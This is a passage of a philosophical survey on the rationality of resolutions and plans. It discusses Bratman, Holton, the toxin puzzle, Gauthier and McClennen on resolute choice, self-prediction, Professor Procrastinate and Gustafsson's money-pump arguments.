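Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a person who values both a pleasant dinner and productive work afterwards. One glass of wine improves the dinner, but a second spoils the work, so she has a policy of stopping at one. When someone offers her a second glass, she briefly prefers to have it, just this once. She has learned nothing new, and thinking about the offer takes her very little effort.

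A habit of not reconsidering would protect her if she never asked herself whether to accept. If she does ask, it is hard to see how she could rationally refuse, as Hinchman (2017) explains in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*. Her intention is meant to make following through rational even if she would abandon it on further thought. Yet she is the one acting now, and it seems her present perspective should decide what is rational.

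The philosopher Richard Holton sets out two simple answers in lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009). Both accept Bratman's "linking principle", that an agent should not form an intention if it believes it should rationally revise that intention when the time comes. On the first answer, what the diner should do at the table depends on what she prefers at the table, so she cannot rationally resolve to stop at one glass and has to plan as a sophisticated chooser does. On the second, it depends on what she preferred when she made the resolution. She can then resolve to stop, but she has little left to decide when the wine comes, and Holton compares her to a machine locked into its plan.

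Bratman's 1999 answer brings in a later time, the end of the plan. His no-regret condition has two parts:

- if the agent keeps to the plan, it will be glad at the plan's end that it did;
- if the agent abandons the plan, it will regret at the plan's end that it did.

The diner meets both parts, because at the end of the evening she will be glad, with her work done, if she refused the second glass, and sorry if she accepted it. So it can be rational for her to refuse, even though at the table she would rather accept.

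In the 2005 paper, Bratman argues that her later view should count because people who make plans normally identify with how they will see things later. He grants that her policy has a presumption in its favour even after she has thought again, but says that a contrary preference would normally override it, and that to hold otherwise would be "policy worship". If she expects to regret acting on that preference, however, it loses its usual authority. He also gives an argument that doesn't depend on regret. The policy organises her conduct over many evenings, while the wish for this glass concerns only the present, so the policy has a better claim to represent where she stands.

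To apply the condition, the diner needs more self-knowledge than the traveller did in the example of the flight home. He had to know that he usually follows his plans, whereas she has to forecast accurately how she would feel after each of two evenings, only one of which will happen. She does not have to predict which one she will choose.

Holton tests the condition with the case of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with. All three can see that he should settle on one and arrange his life accordingly. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he will not regret abandoning either commitment, so the second part of the condition fails. If he is discontented by nature, he will regret whatever he does, so the first part fails. It seems that regret can depend on temperament as well as on how good the choice was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy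 notes that Bratman allows exceptions to the requirement to avoid regret, because regret can be misguided. But this does not help with the contented Yuri, who feels no regret.

### Changing the present preference

On Bratman's 1999 view, the diner rationally acts against her preference at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bratman moved away from this idea in work from 2014 and 2018, suggesting that an agent may instead be under rational pressure to change its present preference.

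The manuscript of the later essay, Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), develops the suggestion with the case of a party guest. In the morning she resolves to have one drink, knowing that at the party she will think it better to have more. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her own judgment at that moment, which looks like a failure to govern herself. If she drinks heavily, she abandons her plan and so fails to govern herself over time. Yet people usually think of willpower as a clear example of self-government.

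Bratman's solution is to suppose that an agent who resolved to have only one drink at a party also cares about governing her own life over time. Because of her resolution, this aim now supports stopping at one. If she cares about it enough, it changes what she favours overall, and her evaluation of the drinks can shift back in favour of stopping. She then refuses a second drink without acting against her evaluation. If other things matter more to her at the party, she has another drink.

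Bratman defends this aim against the charge that it is only a taste for tidiness by comparing a plan carried out over time to people acting together. People who share a project have intentions that refer to one another, and they try to make the details fit. A planner's earlier and later intentions are connected in much the same way. He prefers this comparison to McClennen's idea of a bargain between selves because the earlier self is gone when the later one acts and cannot respond if the later one breaks the deal. However, the aim does not support an act that the agent expects to regret at the plan's end, such as drinking the toxin in the toxin puzzle. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman calls the resulting position "modest plan conservatism".

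This revision makes willpower less puzzling but also less distinctive. Once the partygoer's evaluation has shifted back, she is doing what she now favours, which an orthodox decision theorist could accept. To predict in the morning whether her resolution will work, she also has to estimate how much she will care about self-government by the evening.

### Holton on keeping the question closed

Holton thinks refusing to reconsider can also explain how people resist temptation. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary desires that the agent expects to have. Deciding to work tonight despite expected distractions involves a resolution, but choosing a restaurant for dinner usually does not. Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, explains that in the later version of the theory a resolution also includes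 a second intention, not to abandon the first when those temptations arise.

Holton separates reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it. A smoker who is giving up has to remember that she is giving up, or she will light a cigarette out of habit. Rehearsing the resolution leaves it in force, while reconsidering it means suspending it, and people who suspend a resolution under strong temptation often drop it. In his view, willpower is mainly the effort of refusing to reconsider. He cites the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see either reward were worse at waiting than those who could see neither. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies made them reconsider, although it could also have made them want the cookies more.

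The same distinction supports Holton's argument that keeping a resolution is rational. Suppose the smoker could reasonably give up either today or next week, and resolves on today. Her only reason to skip this morning's cigarette then seems to be the resolution itself, which looks like bootstrapping. Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question. If she reopens it anyway, other considerations may outweigh the resolution. He compares her to people living under a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for them to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division.

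Holton therefore accepts only a weak version of the linking principle. An agent should not form an intention that it believes it should later reconsider and revise, but it may form one that it would rightly revise if it happened to reconsider. He gives the example of an officer who knows that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With time to calculate the attacker's exact position, the officer could stop the attack with a single missile. Other attacks will need attention, so the officer plans a barrage across the whole arc. The calculation would lead to a better shot, but it is reasonable not to stop and do it.

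Bratman accepts this kind of reasoning for many ordinary plans. As Ginet explains, he and Holton disagree about resolutions where the agent has learned nothing new. Holton thinks a general habit of not reconsidering without new information can justify keeping them. Bratman objects that people often do reconsider when tempted, and that willpower in those cases needs another explanation.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises a different difficulty, which is that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. A smoker who wants a cigarette badly enough to drop her resolution may also drop her intention not to reconsider it. Holton's earlier paper offers a possible answer because it treats willpower as a separate ability that effort uses up and practice strengthens. But then, to tell whether her resolution will hold, the agent also has to know how much willpower she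 has and how tired she is likely to be.

### Stopping without a prior resolve

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), doubt that every case of this kind calls for resolve. They consider projects with no definite moment of completion, such as writing a good book. Missing any one hour of work would not prevent the book from being written, and there is often something more attractive to do. But someone who always chose the more attractive option would never write it.

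The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of a person who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never determines whether she finishes, but she has to stop at some point. Bratman's planner might decide to stop at three o'clock and keep to that. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she can be rational without any such plan. On their view, because she has the project of writing the memo, she may at any moment do something other than what would be best at that moment. She is rational as long as she uses this permission often enough to finish the memo, even if she never resolved to do so.

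This works well where many small choices add up, as for Quinn's self-torturer. It is less helpful with the second glass of wine, which spoils the evening's work by itself. Even with the memo, she still has to decide when to use the permission. Each time she puts off the work, she relies on stopping later, so without a plan she has to keep judging how much time is left and whether she will use it. A plan to stop at three would spare her many of those judgements if she kept to it.

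### Closed questions and reopened ones

Bratman and McClennen disagree about the half-finished project from the opening example. At time 1, the agent would rather take the immediate 6 than wait for the 10. On Bratman's 1992 account, an agent with good habits will usually just continue, without comparing the two. But he says that if it deliberates from scratch, it should consider only what will happen from then on, and should therefore abandon the project. In his later work, expected regret or a concern for governing oneself over time can make continuing the rational choice.

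McClennen's agent can make the same comparison and still continue. McClennen also calls his policy "nonreconsideration", but he extends it to cases where the agent can plainly see that stopping would be better if it set the plan aside. Bratman mostly explains why an agent does not reopen a settled question, while McClennen defends acting on the plan even after the agent has reopened it.

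## Can an agent commit without predicting that it will follow through?

An agent may be unable to adopt a plan that it expects to drop. If so, every commitment depends on a forecast of the agent's own later conduct, and committing to a plan would not replace self-prediction.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case in which a person is rewarded for intending an act, whether or not she does it. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. If she earns the money, she will have it hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she will then be free to change her mind.

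She would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars, so the offer looks easy. She first thinks of intending to drink, collecting the money and then leaving the toxin alone, but if she plans at midnight to change her mind in the morning, she does not intend to drink. Signing a contract that hands her fortune to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink would give her a reason to drink, but the billionaire forbids such outside incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she can only keep telling herself firmly that she will drink.

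In the project example from the opening section, the agent receives 10 because it continues, but in the toxin case the whole reward comes from having intended to drink, so drinking earns nothing. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, explain why standard decision theory has trouble with the toxin case. For an ideal agent in an ordinary decision tree, an intention is just a plan, and its only extra use is to break ties between equally good plans. In the toxin case, the intention itself has effects, and the demand to act as one intends conflicts with the demand to choose the best available outcome.

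A common explanation of the woman's difficulty runs as follows:

1. Tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
2. She knows this and takes herself to be rational, so she is confident that she will not drink.
3. Nobody can intend to do something that she is confident she will not do.
4. So she cannot intend to drink.

The third step is the belief condition on intention. If this condition is correct, an agent cannot commit to an act while predicting that it won't follow through.

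### Whether she should drink

Kavka thinks she cannot win the money because of the reasons she has, not because of her beliefs about what she will do. In his view, intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The money gives the woman a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so she cannot form the intention at will, just as she could not make herself believe something without evidence. Kavka allows one exception, for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person would have a reason to drink in the afternoon, and so could intend to.

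Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that an ordinary rational agent can form the intention and that it is then rational to drink. He begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both gain by harvesting together. The farmer who harvests first is about to retire to Florida, so returning his neighbour's help would be work with no benefit to him. His neighbour will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the favour, and the first farmer can't do that unless he believes he will keep his word. If he thinks that he is rational and that a rational person in his position would break his word, he has to harvest alone.

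Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood rationality, which should not prevent him from achieving his own aims. On Gauthier's account, keeping an assurance is rational if giving and keeping it leaves the agent better off than giving none. The toxin plan meets this condition because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier adds that the woman would gladly spend a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into her mouth in the morning, if the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, but simply making up her mind would spare her that night.

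The same condition counts against most threats. A farmer might threaten to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour helps. If the neighbour still refuses, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made it. He can foresee that he would have no good reason to carry out the threat, so he cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier's agent therefore still predicts its own conduct, by working out what it would be rational to do when the time comes. It can expect to drink the toxin because it accepts a different standard of rationality.

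McClennen also thinks the agent should drink, but he changes the story. In his version, as Bratman reports it, the billionaire's machine checks for the capacity to act on the plan as well as for the intention. A resolute chooser has a policy of sticking to profitable plans like this one, so it forms the intention, receives the money and drinks. A woman who wrongly believed that she would drink might still have the intention and get paid in Kavka's version, but she would get nothing in McClennen's.

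Bratman sides with Kavka. If the woman deliberates in the afternoon, she will compare only the prospects still open to her, a painless afternoon and a painful one. It will be obvious that she should not drink, so Bratman's theory requires her to reconsider. She would also regret drinking at the plan's end, so the plan fails his no-regret condition. His linking principle therefore rules out forming the intention. She lacks the belief that drinking would be rational, and that belief is a judgement about what she ought to do as well as a basis for predicting what she will do.

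On all of these views, the agent needs some accurate idea of its later situation. Kavka's agent must foresee whether it will have a reason to act, while Gauthier's and Bratman's agents must also foresee what rationality will require. McClennen's agent needs the ability to follow through, and it would have to know that it has this ability to be confident of being paid.

### What an intention requires the agent to believe

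Someone who has no reason to drink a toxin is normally sure that they won't drink it. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes an exception named Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-lethal toxin near him, in his sleep or by mistake if necessary, unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, which he would need a reason to do.

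When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted has no more reason to drink the toxin than anyone else. But he is going to drink it anyway, so he has nothing to gain by giving up an intention to drink it. He forms the intention and wins the million. Mele concludes that other people fail to form the intention because they are convinced they won't even try to drink. Under his belief condition, nobody can intend to do something later while convinced that they won't even try to do it.

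This is a weak condition, because it requires only that the agent lack a certain belief. A man who has no idea whether he will get up for a run tomorrow can meet it. Mele also mentions a slightly stronger proposal, under which the man could not intend to run if he thought he probably wouldn't. Other philosophers, including Paul Grice, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, have argued that an intention requires the agent to hold certain beliefs. If these include the belief that it will do what it intends, an agent could not commit itself without predicting that it will follow through.

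Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that Ted can win but thinks Mele's explanation leaves out why ordinary people are convinced that they won't try to drink. He distinguishes a normative reason, which would justify an act, from a motivating reason, which explains what moved the agent to do it. People can intend to do things that they think nothing justifies, but in his view they cannot intend to do something if they believe that no motive of theirs could explain their doing it. Most people know that nothing will move them to drink once the money is in the bank, whereas Ted knows that his intention will persist and move him to drink.

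This suggests that a resolute chooser could form the intention if it knew that its attachment to the plan would still move it to drink in the afternoon. It would need to know this about its own motives, even if it did not think that drinking was justified.

Bratman's no-regret condition relies on a forecast of later feelings, but Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, gives a counterexample. A man is about to join a cult that he expects will teach him to hate his parents. He can obviously intend to spend a loving week with them first, even though he expects to regret it later. Hinchman replaces the forecast of actual regret with an imagined look back from the plan's end. This imagined look back follows how the man makes sense of his life when he forms the intention, so he does not need to predict what he will actually feel.

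### Predicting a choice while making it

The decision theorists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a deliberating agent cannot assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between, a claim known by Levi's phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". If this also applied to the agent's later choices, the agent could neither predict those choices, as sophisticated choice requires, nor be confident that it would follow through on its plan.

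Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. In the weak version, an agent cannot give any of its present options a probability of zero or one. In the strong version, it cannot give them any probability. Spohn's argument for the strong version starts from the common practice of measuring someone's probabilities by the bets she would accept. If she thinks an event has a probability of 0.6, she should be willing to pay up to 60 for a bet that pays 100 if it happens, and up to 6 for a bet that pays 10.

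Suppose a diner values a glass of red wine at 10 and a glass of white at 12, and is certain she will choose whatever is best for her. She can take one of these bets on ordering red.

| Bet on red | Net gain if she orders red | Red plus the bet | White without a bet | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 90 to win 100 | 10 | 20 | 12 | Takes the bet and orders red |
| Pay 1 to win 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 | Refuses the bet and orders white |

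She would pay nine-tenths of the prize for one bet but refuse to pay half of it for the other. No single probability of ordering red fits both decisions, because she can make sure she wins either bet and cares only about how much she would gain.

Rabinowicz suggests that probabilities may not be so closely tied to bets, so the diner could have a probability for ordering red that her betting did not reveal. He also finds it odd that the strong version would make her give up a well-supported estimate. The day before, she might have estimated, on good evidence, a 70 percent chance that she would order red. At the table she still has the evidence and remembers the estimate, yet she is supposed to abandon it. A defender could answer that she keeps the estimate but cannot use it while choosing, as if one part of her mind made predictions and another made choices.

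In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues that an agent can judge how likely she is to take each of her options while she is deliberating. She can think that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. She is uncertain about what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If her probabilities vanished when she began deliberating and came back when she finished, neither change would be a response to evidence.

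The philosopher James Joyce, replying to Levi in 2002, also thought the betting argument relied on a faulty way of measuring belief. He argued that agents' beliefs about their own decisions are self-fulfilling. The diner's growing confidence that she will order red helps cause her to order it, but doesn't justify the order. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) finds less disagreement here than it seems, because Joyce's conclusion depends on how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

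An agent can predict that it will do something without having decided to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of neuroscientists who control a volunteer's behaviour through a brain implant and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts that she will go for a walk, but she has not decided to. A decision also gives an agent a view of its future, but that view is based on its reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely.

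The debate has not ended. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, rejected Rabinowicz's criticisms, and *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) grants that Hájek refutes some of the arguments but says he overlooks the most plausible version of the view. For planning, the scope of the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction matters more than whether it is true. As Rabinowicz notes, most of its defenders apply it only to an agent's current options. Levi thought an agent could assign probabilities to its later choices. The claim therefore does not prevent a sophisticated chooser from forecasting those choices, or give a resolute chooser a reason not to ask whether it will follow through.

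Links between present and later choices create a complication. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight while believing that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. If he cannot have a probability for tonight's choice, he cannot have one for Tuesday's either. An agent who commits creates such a link on purpose. Suppose a woman believes that she will drink the toxin tomorrow if and only if she resolves to do so tonight. On Levi's view, she has no probability for drinking it while she is still deciding whether to resolve.

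She can still ask how likely she would be to drink if she did resolve. Rabinowicz points out that an agent might have probabilities for what would follow from each act without having probabilities for the acts themselves. Someone deciding whether to adopt a plan needs this kind of conditional forecast, and Levi's view allows it.

### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a professor who knows that his resolutions tend to fail. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, though only his own later choices would stop him. If he declined, someone else would write a reasonably good review.

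His three outcomes rank in the same order as those of the half-finished project. Accepting and writing is like finishing the project, declining is like securing the smaller reward, and accepting without writing is like abandoning the project.

Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, which evaluates an act by what would actually happen if the agent performed it. If the professor accepted, he would not write the review, so he ought to decline. They also say he ought to accept and write, since doing both would have the best result. He therefore ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Actualism also seems too lenient, because the professor escapes an obligation through his own laziness.

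Possibilists such as Michael Zimmerman think he ought to accept. He could write the review, so accepting is part of the best course of action he could follow over time, and his later unwillingness doesn't excuse him. But if he accepts and then, as expected, doesn't write it, he brings about the worst of the three outcomes, and much of the harm falls on the editor and the book's author.

Douglas Portmore's securitism, set out in his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, falls between these views. It counts a future course of action as an option only if the agent can secure it now. Roughly, this means that the agent could now have intentions and other attitudes that would lead it to carry out the whole course. In Jackson and Pargetter's story, the professor would not write the review, but they don't specify whether a firm resolution would change that.

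| If the professor accepted | Actualism | Possibilism | Securitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would not resolve firmly and so would not write, though a firm resolution is within his power and would work | Decline | Accept | Accept |
| He would not write, whatever he resolved now | Decline | Accept | Decline |

Sophisticated choice resembles actualism, since both treat the agent's later choices as facts to plan around. Resolute choice can look like possibilism because it aims for the best plan, but it agrees with actualism too when the professor is resolute. His resolve means that he would in fact write the review, so all three theories imply that he should accept.

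If the professor lacks that resolve, possibilism still implies that he should accept, but McClennen's pragmatic argument does not, because accepting would serve his ends badly. McClennen's view is therefore closest to securitism. An agent who can keep to plans can secure more courses of action, and can then choose the best of them. This also clarifies the dispute with Seidenfeld about which plans are available. A plan can still be available even if the agent would later prefer something else, but it is unavailable if no resolution the agent could make now would lead them to carry it out.

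The three theories concern what the professor ought to do given the facts about him, which he may not know. To follow actualism, he has to estimate what he would do if he accepted, and to follow securitism, what he would do if he accepted with the firmest resolution he could manage. Possibilism is simpler to follow because he only has to judge whether he is able to write the review, but this means ignoring the evidence that he won't.

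Predictions of one's own failure can become excuses, but *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that this does not justify a complete ban on them. Someone can responsibly plan for a failure she expects, though the standard she would meet if she were fully rational and strong-willed still has some independent force. If the professor declines the review because he knows he would never write it, his decision may be sensible, but he still falls short of what he could have done.

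### How much self-belief a commitment needs

An agent doesn't need to believe much about itself to form an intention. On Mele's condition, the professor can sincerely intend to write the review as long as he isn't convinced that he won't even try. But accepting may still be unwise, since declining would be better than accepting and then failing. For accepting to be wise, he also needs some confidence that he would write the review if he resolved to, and how much depends on what he would gain by succeeding and lose by failing.

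The professor does not need a full forecast of his later preferences. He can expect to find the review tedious in March and still accept, if he has good reason to think he will write it anyway. Deciding may add to his confidence, as Joyce's account of self-fulfilling beliefs suggests. But if he has sincerely accepted ten earlier reviews and written none, making the same decision again gives him little reason to expect a different result. He would need evidence that something had changed, such as his motives or his ability to resist distraction.

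An agent can also underestimate itself. Suppose the woman in McClennen's version of the toxin story would stick to a plan to drink, but past failures have convinced her that she wouldn't even try. Under Mele's condition, she cannot intend to drink, so she loses the million dollars even though she has the capacity the machine tests for.

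## Is it rational to follow a plan one would now reject?

An agent may have good grounds for expecting to carry out its plan. But when the time comes to act, its reasons for adopting the plan may no longer hold, and it may see a better option. The main philosophical objection to resolute choice is that, in such a case, the agent's earlier adoption of the plan gives it no reason to follow it.

### Can a decision create a reason?

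The half-finished project from the opening section shows why Bratman worried about bootstrapping. At time 1, continuing is worth 5 and abandoning is worth 6. If having planned to continue added 2 to the value of continuing, continuing would be the better choice. But planning to spend the day counting blades of grass would also add 2 to the value of doing that. John Broome argues more generally that people who have no reason to do something cannot plausibly give themselves one just by intending to do it.

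Intentions still make some difference to what is rational. Someone who intends an end but refuses to intend the means she knows are necessary is making a mistake, and this is hard to explain if intentions never give reasons. Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* sorts the main positions. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think intentions matter only as tie-breakers, when a person has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Bratman and Broome reject both views, and Brunero offers a new version of the bootstrapping objection that counts against both. Piller's *The Bootstrapping Objection* (2013) argues that every version of Broome's objection fails.

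Even if intentions can break ties, that would not help the agent with the half-finished project, because 6 and 5 are not tied. Gauthier avoids bootstrapping in another way, by restricting later deliberation without adding value to the planned act. Mintoff (2002) explains in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* that a commitment passes Gauthier's test if it leaves the agent better off than making none, and that the agent then considers only acts compatible with it. A commitment to finish the project passes, so the agent never compares continuing with abandoning. A critic can still ask why the agent should accept the restriction at time 1, when it would do better without it.

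### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson (2022) takes up that question in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends expected utility theory by describing how agents who violate it would pay for things they could have kept for free. His first example is a dean who offers a candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs him only a little money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The candidate starts with A. The dean lets him swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 each time. The candidate ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

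Foresight protects him from a simple version of this scheme, in which only the last swap costs $20. He can predict that if he took B, he would then accept the last swap and end up with A minus $20, which he likes less than C. He therefore swaps A for C and refuses B. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a scheme that exploits even a sophisticated candidate, because the exploiter repeats any offer he refuses. But its backward induction assumes that the candidate would still trust his own rationality after making an irrational choice.

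*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption with the Upfront Money Pump. In the dean example, the candidate again starts with contract A. The dean makes up to three offers, all known in advance, and stops as soon as the candidate accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | A minus $20 | Goes on to offer 2, where he would take B | Accepts, because he prefers A minus $20 to B |
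| 2. Swap A for B | B | Goes on to offer 3, where he would take C | Accepts, because he prefers B to C |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | Keeps A and pays nothing | Accepts, because he prefers C to A |

Working up from the last row, the candidate finds that he should pay $20 for a contract he already has.

To see why this requires so little trust, suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. He would then reach the second offer still trusting himself. If it were rational to refuse that one too, he would expect to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is irrational and he would take B. He also prefers A minus $20 to B, so refusing the first offer was irrational after all. If his preferences stay the same when the options differ by only a cent, a longer series of offers can cost him more than a million dollars.

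A resolute candidate plans to refuse all three offers and keeps A without paying. Only the last refusal goes against his preferences. If he will refuse the third offer, refusing the second gets him A instead of B, and refusing the first gets him A instead of A minus $20. He prefers A in both cases. But at the third offer he must turn down C, which he prefers to A.

He can pick a best plan even though he likes each contract less than one of the others. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some alternative is preferred both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. This rule permits A, B and C but excludes A minus $20, because A is preferred to both A minus $20 and B. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle "benign" if the agent can make an acceptable choice from the whole set, and "vicious" if the agent cannot. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle would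 have no plan worth adopting, but McClennen assumes that this never happens.

The reasoning in the table depends on separability, since at each offer the candidate considers only what he can still get. Gustafsson's arguments for most of the axioms of expected utility theory also depend on separability, so he has to show that a rational agent could not simply stick to its plan.

### Six ways to refuse the last offer

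Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature. They differ in what happens when the candidate has adopted the plan to refuse everything and the dean offers him C.

| Approach | What happens at the third offer |
|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | He prefers C but refuses it |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made him prefer A |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan has made him unable to accept C |
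| Second-order | He prefers C, but a further preference for steadfastness makes him refuse it |
| Fine-grained | He prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it" |
| Conservative | He takes C, because he follows the plan only when he does not prefer to depart from it |

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational for the candidate to refuse C and keep A while preferring C. If the description of each outcome already includes everything the candidate cares about, he has no reason left to refuse. By Gauthier's test he should refuse, because without the plan he would have paid the $20. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the third offer the candidate is choosing only between A and C.

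Thoma (2017) gives a better defence in *Advice for the Steady*. She questions the usual assumption that preferences between complete outcomes are the standard for judging an agent's choices. In her view, these preferences summarise more basic desires, such as the candidate's desires for rank and for money. When such desires conflict, several rankings may summarise them equally well. If one of these rankings puts A above C, the candidate serves his desires as well by refusing C as by accepting it. But if he pays $20 to keep A, he loses money he wants and gets nothing for it. Thoma considers this irrational when he could have avoided the loss through choices that were each supported by his desires.

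The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou also looks beyond preferences between pairs of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people see outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, and that a cycle of preferences can include both kinds. Quinn's self-torturer could then rationally stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, even though he would prefer one more step. This helps the candidate less, because someone in that position would probably find A minus $20 about as acceptable as A.

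Thoma's defence works for the candidate because his desires stay the same throughout. She doubts that either Gauthier or McClennen can justify resisting temptation if current preferences are the standard. Gauthier wants to judge whole ways of deliberating, but the viewer in her example, after one television episode, would think it best to deliberate in a way that allowed a second. Gauthier points out that the viewer may still want to resist on future days. Thoma answers that a policy with a single exception for today would suit the viewer even better.

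She also rejects McClennen's idea of cooperation between selves, because the later self never agreed to the arrangement. She compares that self to a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has finished harvesting his field without being asked. Even if the neighbour expected help in return, the farmer may have no reason of his own to give it. If the viewer wanted only one episode all along and her momentary preference does not reflect this, she has an ordinary reason to stop.

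McClennen often describes resolve as a change in how the agent evaluates its later options. Gustafsson thinks this concedes his point, since the candidate escapes the dean only by giving up his cyclic preferences. But Thoma had already pointed out that an agent can adjust its preferences temporarily, so the candidate could change his just for the meeting. She thinks he has a reason not to do this only if he wants his dispositions to choose to stay the same over time and across situations.

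Gustafsson's other objection is that this changes the decision problem. Refusing the first offer while also changing one's preferences is a further option, and it should have its own branch in the tree. The same applies if adopting the plan removes the candidate's ability to accept C, just as sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast is a different option from sailing past them free. Gustafsson adds that these further options may cost too much to be worth taking. If the candidate can bind himself for $5, he should do so, because he would otherwise pay the dean $20. If binding himself costs $30, he should pay the dean. Either way, he pays to keep a contract he could have kept for free by refusing three times.

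Rabinowicz had already answered the objection about added options. He says it would be right if choosing a plan and following it were a single decision, but "a resolute agent is not a robot". The agent faces a new decision at each offer and could still depart from the plan, so the tree is unchanged. This reply seems right for a candidate whose commitment affects how he judges C when the dean offers it, but it does not help a candidate who can no longer accept C. Gustafsson also doubts that adopting a plan normally makes people unable to break it, since those who will keep to their plans could still break them. The constraint approach is therefore better understood as precommitment, which may be well worth using but does not show that a free agent should keep its plan.

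Gustafsson objects to the second-order approach. He argues that a preference strong enough to determine what the candidate does belongs among the candidate's overall preferences, which are what expected utility theory is about. A defender can accept this and include in each outcome whether the candidate kept his plan, as the fine-grained approach does. The candidate can then prefer A with his plan kept to C with his plan broken, even though he would prefer C to A if he had made no plan.

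Gustafsson asks why the candidate should still care about the plan when he gets the third offer. The candidate adopted it to avoid paying the $20, and that danger has passed. Leaving the plan aside, he already preferred C to A when he adopted it. As Broome argued, merely having adopted the plan gives him no reason to keep to it.

A preference against being exploited would not help the candidate either, because taking C at the third offer does not exploit him. He can therefore foresee that if he refuses the first offer, he will take B at the second. At the first offer, he would have to choose B over A minus $20 just to avoid being exploited. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the candidate already knows that he will not keep A for free and should treat that opportunity as lost.

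Gustafsson acknowledges that these arguments limit what a rational agent may care about. He thinks some limit is necessary, since otherwise any series of choices could count as rational under a detailed enough description. He treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He applies this rule to Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Once the coin favours Abigail, she wants Abigail to have it, although without the toss she would be indifferent about which child got it. Gustafsson accepts that her preference is rational, because a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from a child getting it unfairly.

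Keeping a plan might matter in a similar way. Bratman's partygoer cares about governing her own life over time, so she has a reason to keep her resolution that does not come merely from having made it. Gustafsson would need to explain why an agent may care about fairness but not about governing her own life. But this reply covers only agents who have such a concern.

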